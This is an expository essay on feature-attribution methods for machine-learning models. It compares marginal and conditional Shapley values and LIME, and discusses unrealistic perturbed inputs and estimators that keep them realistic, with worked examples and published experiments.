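Suppose X1 and X2 are independent with mean 0, and X3 always equals X1 times X2. A model that returns X3 and a model that multiplies X1 by X2 make the same prediction for every real row, and their average prediction is 0. At (X1, X2, X3) = (2, 1.5, 3), KernelSHAP's method gives the features scores of (0, 0, 3) for the first model and (1.5, 1.5, 0) for the second. These scores are *marginal Shapley values*, meaning that the calculation draws values for absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. The SHAP software calls them "interventional".

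### Spliced digits and broken sentences

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, illustrate the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They keep some of one digit's pixels and fill in the rest from other digits. The five resulting images they print are patchworks that nobody would write. A digit classifier still returns a probability for each class, and the Shapley calculation averages those probabilities like any others.

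LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and few training photographs contain flat grey patches that follow the outlines of objects. In text, the result depends on which words LIME deletes. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "film" and "good" leaves "the was not".

Language models have the same problem. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) argues that SHAP averages over combinations of words that the model has probably never encountered. The paper applied SHAP to a small chat model, Gemma2-2B, which had to pick the illogical one of two statements. When altered words change the model's answer, one would expect those words to score highly, but SHAP scored them higher on average than the remaining words in only 12 per cent of the altered cases. Unrealistic inputs are a plausible cause, but the experiment can't isolate their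 effect, because a Shapley value can differ from the effect of a change even when every input is realistic.

### Two models that agree on all real data

How far apart can the scores of two such models be? Suppose a bank's table has two columns, a and b, that record the same fact from two databases, such as whether the applicant has a savings account. In the data a always equals b, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Compare the models

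f = a and g = 11a − 10b.

| Row (a, b) | Occurs in the data? | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | −10 |

For both models, the explanation of the prediction at (1, 1) starts from a baseline of 0.5. For f, knowing a gives v({a}) = 1, and knowing only b leaves the average at 0.5. So a adds 0.5 whether it is added first or second, b adds nothing, and the marginal Shapley values are (0.5, 0).

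For g, the two impossible rows enter the averages:

- v({a}) = (11 + 1)/2 = 6
- v({b}) = (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5

Adding a first raises v from 0.5 to 6, and adding it second raises v from −4.5 to 1, so a scores 5.5 in both orders. The same calculation gives b a score of −5. The two scores add up to 0.5, as they must. From them, a reader could conclude that a savings account recorded in one database helps the applicant a great deal, while the same account recorded in the other hurts her almost as much. LIME would also distinguish the models. If it queried all four rows, its linear surrogate could fit each model exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 0 for f, and 11 and −10 for g.

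The numbers 11 and −10 are arbitrary. Since a − b = 0 on every real row, we can add any multiple of a − b to f without changing a real prediction. The model (1 + c)a − cb has marginal Shapley values of (1 + c)/2 and −c/2, so we can give b any score by choosing c. Frye and colleagues generalize the argument. If d hidden sources of variation generate n features with little noise, the features satisfy n − d constraints like a − b = 0. Adding the left side of any of these constraints to any input doesn't change the model's output on the data, but it can change the marginal scores.

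### What determines a model's behaviour off the data

Whether a model behaves like f or like g depends on the learning method, often for reasons unrelated to the subject. Training data and a test set from the same population can't distinguish the two, because f and g get identical results on both. A linear regression with a slight ridge penalty would produce roughly (a + b)/2, with marginal scores of (0.25, 0.25). A decision tree would split on one of the two columns and ignore the other, and which column it uses might depend on their order in the file.

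Ordinary training methods are unlikely to produce g, since any penalty on large weights would rule it out. So g proves that the scores can be badly wrong, but it isn't evidence that they usually are. Testing that requires experiments with models that people actually train.

### The evidence on extrapolation

In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) tested permutation importance, an older method related to SHAP. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much the model's error grows. If two features are correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations that are rare or absent in the data. They point out that in a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, the calculation would involve pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

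They generated data from a formula, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The features were independent, except that x1 and x2 had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on samples of 2,000 rows, then averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations.

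With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks overrated x1 and x2, ranking them above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, partly because a linear regression extends the same flat surface into regions without data, and the true relationship here was also flat.

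In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even modest correlations made x1 and x2 look more important than x3, x4 and x5. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the average rank of x1 and x2 stayed at 5 or above, when it should have been 4 (higher ranks mean greater importance).

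To find the cause, they trained forests on a simpler problem, in which y equals x1 plus a little noise and x2 has no influence. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 data points lay along the diagonal of a square, leaving two corners nearly empty. Where there was data, the forests' predictions depended on x1, as they should, but in the nearly empty corners they also depended on x2.

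A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training points that share a leaf with the query. For a query in the empty bottom-right corner, where x1 is high and x2 is low, those points may come from the top right, where x1 is also high, or from the bottom left, where x2 is also low. Trees that use the bottom-left points predict as if x1 were low. Shuffling x2 moves many points into the empty corners, which changes the predictions and makes x2 appear to matter.

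Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on this problem, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation can make an irrelevant feature look important, and it differs from one trained network to the next.

This is strong evidence about permutation importance, but its relevance to LIME and SHAP depends on which rows they query. Hooker and colleagues note that some implementations of Shapley values share the structure they criticize, and KernelSHAP's splicing has that structure. They expect LIME to avoid the problem because it queries the model close to the explained row. That expectation doesn't hold well for LIME's default settings for tabular data, which give distant samples almost as much weight as near ones.

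### How many altered rows are unrealistic?

Mase and colleagues measured how often altered inputs are realistic, using two well-known datasets. They generated rows by drawing each feature separately from its own column, and counted a row as realistic if some actual row resembled it on every feature. For comparison, they applied the same test to held-out real rows.

| Dataset | Held-out real rows that count as realistic | Generated rows that count as realistic |
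| --- | --- | --- |
| Titanic passengers | 90 to 96% | 86% |
| Boston housing | Over 90% | About 13% |

The scale of the problem therefore depends on the data. Mase and colleagues attribute Boston's poor result partly to its larger number of features and partly to the strong patterns between them. The figures also depend on how one defines "resembled". The test is closer to LIME's defaults than to KernelSHAP, which takes all its replacement values from a single background row and so preserves the relationships among them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats the two sampling schemes as separate variants and notes that drawing every feature independently makes the off-manifold problem worse. Analysts in its study nevertheless rated the explanations from independent draws as the clearest.

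A single unrealistic row can change an explanation. For one entry in the Boston data, the model predicted a house price of 28.38 (in thousands of dollars), compared with 13.43 when every feature was set to its average. With the average as the baseline, the crime rate got the highest Shapley value. Mase and colleagues trace this to one row that combined some of the entry's values with average ones, for which the model predicted only 14.17. The training data contained nothing like that row, so they consider the prediction unreliable. Their method, which uses only observed rows, ranked the crime rate among the least important features. The two methods measure different things, so the difference in rankings alone doesn't prove the first one wrong.

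Frye and colleagues built a test in which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features each. In a normal row, all 20 values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1 per cent of rows that were outliers, the first five features had the opposite value to the other fifteen. They trained a model that classified every row correctly as normal or an outlier. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five highest scores.

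About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and about two-thirds at the highest noise level. Splicing rows caused these errors, because mixing a normal row of zeros with a normal row of ones produces an outlier, and the calculation was full of these artificial outliers. When Frye and colleagues sampled the absent features conditional on the present ones, the error rate was far lower. They had designed the data so that only correlations mattered, so these error rates don't show how often explanations fail on typical tabular data.

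More recent work directly measures how far altered inputs are from real ones. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how densely real data surround each altered time series, and how much the altered series as a group differ from the real ones. Conventional masking, which hides parts of a series, moved the inputs further from the real data than the paper's own method did. This result concerns masking in general rather than LIME or SHAP, but the same measurements would work for the samples LIME and SHAP generate.

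### Are the model's answers off the data facts about the model?

Defenders of marginal scores can reasonably reply that a model is a function that returns an output for every row one can type in, whether or not the row could occur, and that an input-to-output claim is about that function. The models f and g differ on the row (1, 0), where f returns 1 and g returns 11, and an explainer that gave them the same scores would miss this difference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that marginal sampling corresponds to an intervention in a causal graph with no arrows between the features. This is the right graph for numbers on a form, because typing a new value into one box leaves the other boxes unchanged.

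A model's outputs for inputs unlike any in the data can also matter in practice. A clerk may mistype an entry, a database may fail to update, or an applicant may falsify one record and forget the other. If an applicant's savings account went missing from the second database, g would raise her score from 1 to 11. An engineer who saw the attribution (5.5, −5) would have good reason to reject g, even though it passes every accuracy test.

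The reply also changes how we should read the extrapolation experiments. Hooker and colleagues distinguish auditing a fixed model from estimating the true relationship behind the data, and they are interested in the second. Their forests gave x2 too much importance compared with the formula that generated the data. But the forests did respond to x2 in the empty corners, so the result was correct as an audit of the forests. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) criticizes LIME and SHAP for using synthetic rows, but it similarly grants that LIME and sampled Shapley values serve a different aim, understanding the model across the whole input space.

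However, the reply holds only if somebody could enter the altered row. If the bank's software calculates X3 from X1 and X2, nobody can submit (2, 1.5, −0.5), and the system has only two inputs. Explaining those two inputs gives each a score of 1.5 under both earlier models, so the disagreement disappears.

The reply also doesn't help someone, such as an auditor, who wants to know which column drives the bank's decisions about its actual applicants. Although f and g give every actual applicant the same prediction, the marginal scores are (0.5, 0) for one model and (5.5, −5) for the other, so the scores must depend on more than those predictions. This can be abused, and Frye and colleagues point out that researchers have built models whose explanations conceal what the models do on real data. Averaging over only the rows in which b matches a would give f and g the same scores, whatever g returns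 elsewhere.

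## Should absent features be drawn with regard to the present ones?

If we average over only the rows in which b matches a, we are choosing values for the absent feature with regard to the present one. Since 2019 researchers have disagreed about whether an explainer should do this or ignore the present feature. The two options give different scores whenever features are correlated, and the original SHAP paper defines its scores with one and calculates them with the other.

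### Two value functions

Write x(S) for the explained row's values of the features in S, and X(R) for the remaining features, which vary from row to row. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x(S), X(R)) ],

where E stands for an average over the values of X(R) in the whole population. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x(S), X(R)) | X(S) = x(S) ],

which averages over only those rows that share the explained row's values for the features in S. The scores that follow from it are *conditional Shapley values*.

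Suppose the number of late payments is the only feature in S, and the loan applicant has four. The marginal calculation sets late payments to four in everybody's row and averages the model's outputs. The conditional calculation averages the predictions only for people who actually have four late payments. Those people probably also have lower incomes and smaller savings than the general population, and their average prediction reflects that.

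If the features were independent, people with four late payments would have the same distribution of incomes and savings as everyone else. Both calculations would then average over the same values for every set S. In the earlier model 2a + 3b + 4ab, a and b are independent, so the scores of 2.5 and 3 are both marginal and conditional Shapley values.

### Defined one way, computed the other

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function. Because the conditional average is hard to calculate, they assume that the features are independent, which makes it equal to the marginal average. KernelSHAP makes this assumption, so on correlated data its values differ from the ones Lundberg and Lee define.

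Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, accepted the definition and tried to correct the calculation. They pointed out that, for someone who knows only the features in S, the conditional average is the guess at the model's prediction with the smallest expected squared error. By this standard, the independence assumption can lead to badly wrong explanations even for a linear model, and real features are very rarely independent. They therefore extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional distributions, which is difficult.

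The original TreeSHAP tried to account for some of the dependence, but it doesn't calculate the conditional average either. If a and b are the two copies of the savings-account column, a tree that returns f = a splits only once, on a. When only b = 1 is known, TreeSHAP follows both branches and averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5. The conditional average is 1, because everyone with b = 1 also has a = 1. Kumar and colleagues explain that TreeSHAP can't calculate this average in general because a tree contains no information about the distribution of features it doesn't use.

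Unlike Aas and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal calculation was correct and the definition was wrong. They wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

### Intervening on the numbers in the row

Their argument starts from the distinction between a person's true features and the numbers that go into the algorithm.

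1. Draw an arrow from each true feature to the corresponding input, and from each input to the output Y. The true features may influence one another or share hidden causes, in any pattern. No arrow runs from one input to another.
2. Intervene on the inputs in S and set them to x(S). This cuts the arrows that lead into them from the true features. The person stays as she was.
3. The other inputs continue to copy their own true features, which the intervention hasn't touched. They therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves.
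4. The expected output is the average of f over that distribution:

E[ Y | do(X(S) = x(S)) ] = E[ f(x(S), X(R)) ].

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, and nobody has to know whether late payments reduce savings to calculate it.

The conditional average corresponds to observing an input instead of setting it. If a clerk finds a 1 in column a of an applicant's row, column b always contains a 1 too, but if the clerk types a 1 into column a of a random applicant's row, column b still contains a 0 half the time.

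Janzing and colleagues' main example is, in effect, this pair of columns with the model f = a. At (1, 1), the conditional value function gives v(∅) = 1/2, v({a}) = 1 and v({b}) = 1, even though the model doesn't use b. So b adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its score is the average, 1/4. With marginal averaging, v({b}) stays at 1/2 and b scores 0.

The nonzero conditional score for b is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing to v, because b does add something to v in the conditional game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states a stricter version of the axiom, in which a feature that never affects the model f must score zero. Marginal scores satisfy this version, but conditional scores do not. In the paper's example of a diabetes model that used three of ten features, conditional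 averaging gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

Janzing and colleagues credit most of their reasoning to Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, published in 2016, before SHAP. The paper describes a hypothetical moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are strongly correlated, and the software approves 20 per cent of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the approval rate stays the same. Randomizing the lifting entry instead raises the rate. The analyst can conclude that lifting ability influences the decisions about women and gender does not, which correlations alone would not have shown.

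The argument seems to me hard to fault as an account of what causes the program's output, but the accompanying experiments are weaker support. Janzing and colleagues built linear models, took each feature's correct score to be its weight times its distance from the average, and found that marginal scores came much closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so their test assumes the marginal definition. Aas and colleagues judge accuracy against the conditional definition, so their comparisons assume that one, and neither set of experiments can settle which definition to use.

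The SHAP software's word "interventional" can suggest a change to the world rather than to the model's inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) prefer "marginal" for this reason in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey whose authors include both creators of SHAP.

### Two models, one explanation

Conditional averaging removes the disagreement between f = a and g = 11a − 10b, which came entirely from rows that do not occur. Among real rows, knowing that a = 1 means that b = 1 too, so for g as for f

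v(∅) = 1/2, v({a}) = v({b}) = v({a, b}) = 1.

| Scores for (a, b) at (1, 1) | f = a | g = 11a − 10b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (1/2, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| Conditional | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Frye and colleagues state the general rule that two models that agree on all real data get the same conditional scores. They regard this as a strong reason to prefer the conditional version.

The rule matters most when somebody has a motive to hide something. Suppose a bank's model uses sex, which can be calculated from the other columns. The bank can replace the sex column in its formula with that calculation. The new model never reads the column, so the marginal score for sex is zero, but it makes the same decision about every real applicant.

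Frye and colleagues tried a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5 per cent of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the two networks' conditional scores were similar. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the zero that the network had stopped treating men and women differently.

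An auditor worried about redlining needs scores that register proxies, since a lender can discriminate by race through postcodes without storing anyone's race. Conditional scores do register proxies, but they don't show which of the correlated features the model uses. Suppose, in an extreme version of the moving company example, that every man can lift the weights and no woman can. If a is lifting ability and b is being male, conditional averaging gives a man (1/4, 1/4) whether the firm hires on lifting ability or on gender. Datta and colleagues note that this difference may decide a discrimination case in the United States, where a firm may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same ambiguity could mislead a model builder who has kept a sensitive feature out of a model, sees it score highly, and wrongly concludes that the model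 responds to it.

Proxies can also be found without conditional scores. Datta and colleagues let the analyst choose which quantity to track while randomising an input. If the quantity is the gap between men's and women's hiring rates, and randomising a feature shrinks it, that feature is a proxy that helps create the gap. This method identifies the column responsible, which a conditional score for gender cannot do. However, randomising inputs creates unrealistic rows, so the method has the problems that come with them.

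### What conditional scores measure

A conditional score depends on the information that a feature carries about the prediction, through whatever route. With a very good model, this becomes information about the outcome itself. Frye and colleagues show that if f gives the true probability of an outcome y for every row, the conditional value function reduces to

v(S) = p(y | x(S)),

the probability of the outcome for people with these values of the features in S. The model has dropped out of the formula.

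The researchers checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added, averaged over all orders of adding the answers. The results matched the conditional scores of the original forest. Conditional scores for a good model can therefore show how useful each feature is for predicting the outcome, without retraining the model. The match does not show whether taking any of these drugs leads people to take another.

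### The cost of a duplicate column

Information is awkward to divide among features because two features can carry the same piece of it. Kumar and colleagues work out what happens to conditional scores when a dataset gains a column C that always equals an existing column B. The calculation below shows this for the earlier model, 2a + 3b + 4ab, at (1, 1).

Add c, an exact copy of b, so that there are six orders instead of two.

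- In two of them a comes first and adds 2. In the other four it follows b or c, which makes no difference since either reveals the other, and it adds 3. Its score is (2 · 2 + 4 · 3)/6 = 2.67.
- In two orders b comes first and adds 2.5. In the order a, b, c it adds 3.5. In the remaining three c has already come, and b adds nothing. Its score is (2 · 2.5 + 3.5)/6 = 1.42, and c gets the same.

| Conditional scores | a | b | c |
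| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the copy | 2.5 | 3 | |
| With the copy | 2.67 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Every score has changed, although the model makes the same prediction for every real row. b used to be the more important feature, but a now scores almost twice as much. Adding the scores of b and c doesn't recover b's old score, because they sum to 2.83 instead of 3. The interaction term causes this mismatch. In a model without one, such as 2a + 3b, the copy would halve b's score and leave a's unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that coincides with it, an audit that lists both will produce different figures from an audit that lists only one, even though the model is effectively the same.

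Adding a column that the model ignores doesn't change marginal scores. If the column duplicates an existing feature, retraining the model can change the scores by spreading its weight over both copies, but this also changes the function being explained.

The conditional calculation can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on American health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the conditional calculation but not to the model, it received credit, and the other features became relatively less important. Waist circumference, which the model did use, predicts body mass index fairly well.

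When features are correlated but are not exact copies, the conditional method moves less credit between them than it does between exact copies. Chen and colleagues explain the row (1, 1, 1) for the model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional scores are both 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of r, the marginal scores do not change, but the conditional scores become 1, 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. A correlation of 0.2 moves only 0.1 from x3 to x2. At 0.99 their conditional scores are nearly equal, and a reader could no longer tell from them that the model's weight on x3 is 1.5 times its weight on x2.

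### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues, who again include both creators of SHAP, argue that the right method depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal scores, which they call "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional scores, which they call "true to the data", for learning about the process that produced the data. They support this with one application of each.

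In the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether an applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal or by conditional score, then replaced up to ten of their values with population averages, in order of rank. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. Conditional scores had ranked some features highly because of their correlations, and changing those features had little effect on the model's output.

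The result is correct but nearly guaranteed, because the log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Each marginal score therefore equals the drop in output when that feature moves to its average, which is the change the test makes. The experiment confirms that marginal scores describe edits to the form. Chen and colleagues present this result as help for applicants who want to know what they must change to receive a loan, but that is a feature-to-prediction question, and the test holds the other features fixed.

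Their second application used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients' samples. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso regression and, with each method, ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The 40 genes appeared earlier in both rankings than they would by chance, and the conditional ranking included more of them by each position in the list.

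This is because the Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the ones it keeps may be the wrong ones. A dropped gene gets a marginal score of zero, but its conditional score includes some of the credit of the genes it is correlated with, so researchers can still find it.

The same mechanism gives credit to genes that have no effect. If a gene that causes the response and one that doesn't always rise and fall together, they get the same conditional score. That may be acceptable when choosing candidates for laboratory tests, where missing a real cause can be worse than testing a few genes that have no effect, but the scores can't replace the tests. The simulation was also easier than the usual case, because the 40 genes caused the response directly and no hidden factor influenced both the genes and the response.

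Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to spread weight across correlated features instead of picking one. Its marginal scores recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's marginal scores did, with results similar to those of the conditional approach. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Conditional averaging was therefore unnecessary here, which weakens the case for conditional scores even in their best application.

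### Smoking, genes and chest pain

Readers can easily misread "true to the data" as "true to the world". Marginal scores support claims about the model's inputs and outputs, while conditional scores support claims about how much information a feature gives about the model's prediction. Neither kind uses knowledge of how the other features would change if one of them changed in reality.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) illustrates the gap with an example. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes chest pain. A model predicts cancer from smoking alone, and the analyst asks for scores for the gene, smoking, and chest pain.

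Marginal averaging gives all the credit to smoking and none to the gene. This describes the program correctly. But a person born without the gene would have been less likely to smoke, and so would probably have received a lower prediction. Giving the gene zero credit seems inconsistent with that effect. Conditional averaging gives the gene some credit, but it also gives credit to chest pain because people with chest pain are more likely to be smokers, even though a painkiller would change neither their smoking nor the model's prediction.

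Crediting the gene but not the chest pain requires knowing which features cause which. Basu proposes a third value function that uses this information, in which absent features respond to the present ones according to a causal graph. The graph cannot be inferred from the data alone, because in the data the gene and the chest pain are both just correlated with smoking.

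## Can the altered inputs be kept realistic?

Researchers can learn from data which combinations of features occur, though not which features cause which. Since 2019 they have used these combinations to keep impossible rows out of LIME and SHAP. Most of their methods estimate likely values for the absent features, given the present ones. A few keep the marginal calculation and discard altered rows that look unrealistic or give them less weight.

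### Estimating the absent features

Aas and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the values of the absent features. Each uses the training data and the explained row's values for the features in S to sample values for the rest. KernelSHAP then runs as usual with these values in place of randomly chosen ones.

The *Gaussian* estimator assumes the features jointly follow a normal distribution, so it fits only their means, variances and correlations. Suppose late payments and penalty fees are each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. If an applicant's late payments are 2 standard deviations above average, marginal sampling still draws her penalty fees from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whereas the Gaussian estimator draws them from one with mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

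The *Gaussian copula* estimator is for features whose individual distributions are far from normal, for example skewed. It replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution, draws the absent features as above, and converts the results back to the original scale.

The *nearest-case* estimator, which Aas and colleagues call "empirical", assumes no particular distribution. It measures the distance D between each training row and the explained row, using only the features in S, and gives the row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²). It then takes values for the absent features from the rows with the largest weights. The estimate is noisy when σ is small because few rows count, but a large σ includes rows that don't resemble the explained row. As σ grows without limit, the method reverts to KernelSHAP.

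The circle from the earlier example shows how much the realism of the altered inputs depends on the estimator's assumptions. For points spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the two coordinates is 0, so the Gaussian estimator treats them as independent. When it keeps the first coordinate of (1, 0), it produces points such as (1, 0.7), well off the circle. The nearest-case estimator uses points whose first coordinate is close to 1. Their second coordinates are close to 0, so its altered points stay near the circle.

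In one test, Aas and colleagues explained a boosted tree model with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, which they simulated so that they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. The average absolute error was 1.18 for both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, 0.53 with the copula, 0.38 with the Gaussian estimator and 0.31 with nearest cases. A combination of the last two had the lowest error, 0.20. It used nearest cases when S had at most three features and the Gaussian estimator for larger sets, because close matches become scarce as the number of features to match grows.

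They also applied the combination to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The combined method agreed well with KernelSHAP on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but not on the highest balance in the checking account, which depends on many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. The example shows that the choice of method can reverse an explanation, but not which method is more accurate, because nobody knows the true conditional scores for this model.

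### Learning the averages with neural networks

Frye and colleagues built two estimators for more complex data. The generative one is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each row into a few hidden numbers and another reconstructs the row from them. A third network learns to infer the hidden numbers from only the features that are present. Together, the networks turn a partial row into complete artificial rows, which the explainer feeds to the black-box model.

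The supervised estimator is a network g that learns to predict the black-box model's output from a row in which a placeholder value, −1, replaces every absent feature. Since the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest squared error, a well-trained g returns v(S) directly. The explainer queries the black-box model only on real rows, so the model never has to extrapolate. However, each black-box model needs its own g, whereas the generative estimator can be reused for any model that uses the same data.

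To compare the two, Frye and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the model's prediction for a whole row and the estimate from part of it. This error can't reach zero, because part of a row doesn't determine the rest. For the survey of drug use, which has only ten yes-or-no features, they could calculate the minimum:

- Marginal sampling: 0.0634
- Generative estimator: 0.0536
- Supervised estimator: 0.0441
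- Lowest possible error: 0.0436

The generative estimator thus removed about half of the avoidable error, and the supervised one removed nearly all of it. The methods ranked the same way on census records, measurements of abalone (a shellfish) and images of digits. For the digits, the error was 0.0448 with neither estimator, 0.0257 with the generative one and 0.0121 with the supervised one.

### The estimator is a second black box

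An estimator of this kind is a fitted model, with errors that the reader of an explanation can't see. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares about twenty estimators, including the ones above. Some draw artificial values for the absent features. Others predict the model's output from the features that are present, using either one regression for all sets S or a separate regression for each set.

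In simulations with eight normally distributed features, the Gaussian estimator, which correctly assumed that distribution, usually had the smallest errors when features were correlated. Assuming independence was accurate when the features were independent but often the worst choice when they were strongly correlated. With 100 training rows instead of 1,000, assuming independence did better relative to the other methods, which need data to learn how the features depend on each other.

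On real data, Olsen and colleagues used an error measure much like that of Frye and colleagues. The figures below can be compared only within a row, and the correlations are for continuous features.

| Dataset | Mean absolute correlation | Error if we assume independence | Best fitted estimator | Worst fitted estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone, without sex | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.17 | 5.64 |
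| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.168 |
| Red wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.202 |
| Adult (census) | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.085 |

For the abalone data, where lengths and weights rise and fall together, even the worst estimator was clearly better than ignoring the dependence between features, but for the wine and census data, a bad choice of estimator was worse than ignoring it. A regression of the same type as the black-box model tended to do well. For example, separate random forests best explained the wine model, which was itself a random forest.

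Olsen and colleagues got their worst census result from their implementation of Frye and colleagues' supervised network. Frye and colleagues had found the same kind of network to be the best estimator on the same data. The two teams explained different models and weighted the sets S differently. Frye and colleagues train and test the network on sets of every size about equally often, whereas Olsen and colleagues count each set once. With 14 features, sets of six to eight features make up 58 per cent of all sets but only about a fifth of the network's training. This mismatch may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, an estimator's performance in one paper is weak evidence that it will work on another model.

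Good estimates can also take a lot of computing time. The best estimator for the census needed a separate regression for each of 16,382 sets of features and took 35 days of processor time to explain 162 predictions. A variational autoencoder came close, with an error of 0.027, in five and a half days. Sampling that ignored dependence between features took 70 minutes. Most of the computation for the regressions happens before the first explanation, so they suit a bank that explains thousands of decisions by one model better than an analyst who wants to understand a single case.

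A user can calculate this error on held-out rows for a chosen estimator and for plain marginal sampling. An estimator that doesn't beat marginal sampling is not worth using. This check ranks estimators but doesn't show how far the best one is from the truth. It also measures errors in v(S) rather than in the scores. Olsen and colleagues note that errors of opposite sign in different sets can cancel in the Shapley formula, although in their simulations errors in v(S) and errors in the scores mostly rose and fell together.

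### LIME with realistic samples

LIME needs no value function, so the remedy is to change its samples or their weights. Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, generate the samples with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial rows and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. They give the generator the categorical values of the row being explained so that the samples resemble it, and use the discriminator to throw out unrealistic samples. They then fit a generalized linear model to the rest and report its coefficients. According to Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Qiu and colleagues instead measure how similar the altered inputs are to real data and build this measure into LIME.

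Realistic samples make the regression harder because their features are correlated. In the earlier example of two identical columns, the only realistic rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1). On these rows, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the model f = a perfectly. With its ridge penalty, LIME would give each column a coefficient of 0.5, as it would for g = 11a − 10b.

If the correlation is below 1, the regression can separate the features. For the model f = a, the regression coefficients are again 1 and 0, so LIME, unlike conditional Shapley values, doesn't credit an unused feature merely for being correlated with a used one. For non-linear models, however, the sampling error grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times what it would be with independent features and an equally good fit. An unused feature can also get credit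 if it helps the linear surrogate approximate a curve in the model.

### Discarding unrealistic rows

Taufiq and colleagues try to keep the advantages of marginal averaging, which Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier defended with Janzing. Their method, *ManifoldShap*, takes the black-box model, background data and a region Z where real data lie. Its value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S)), X in Z ].

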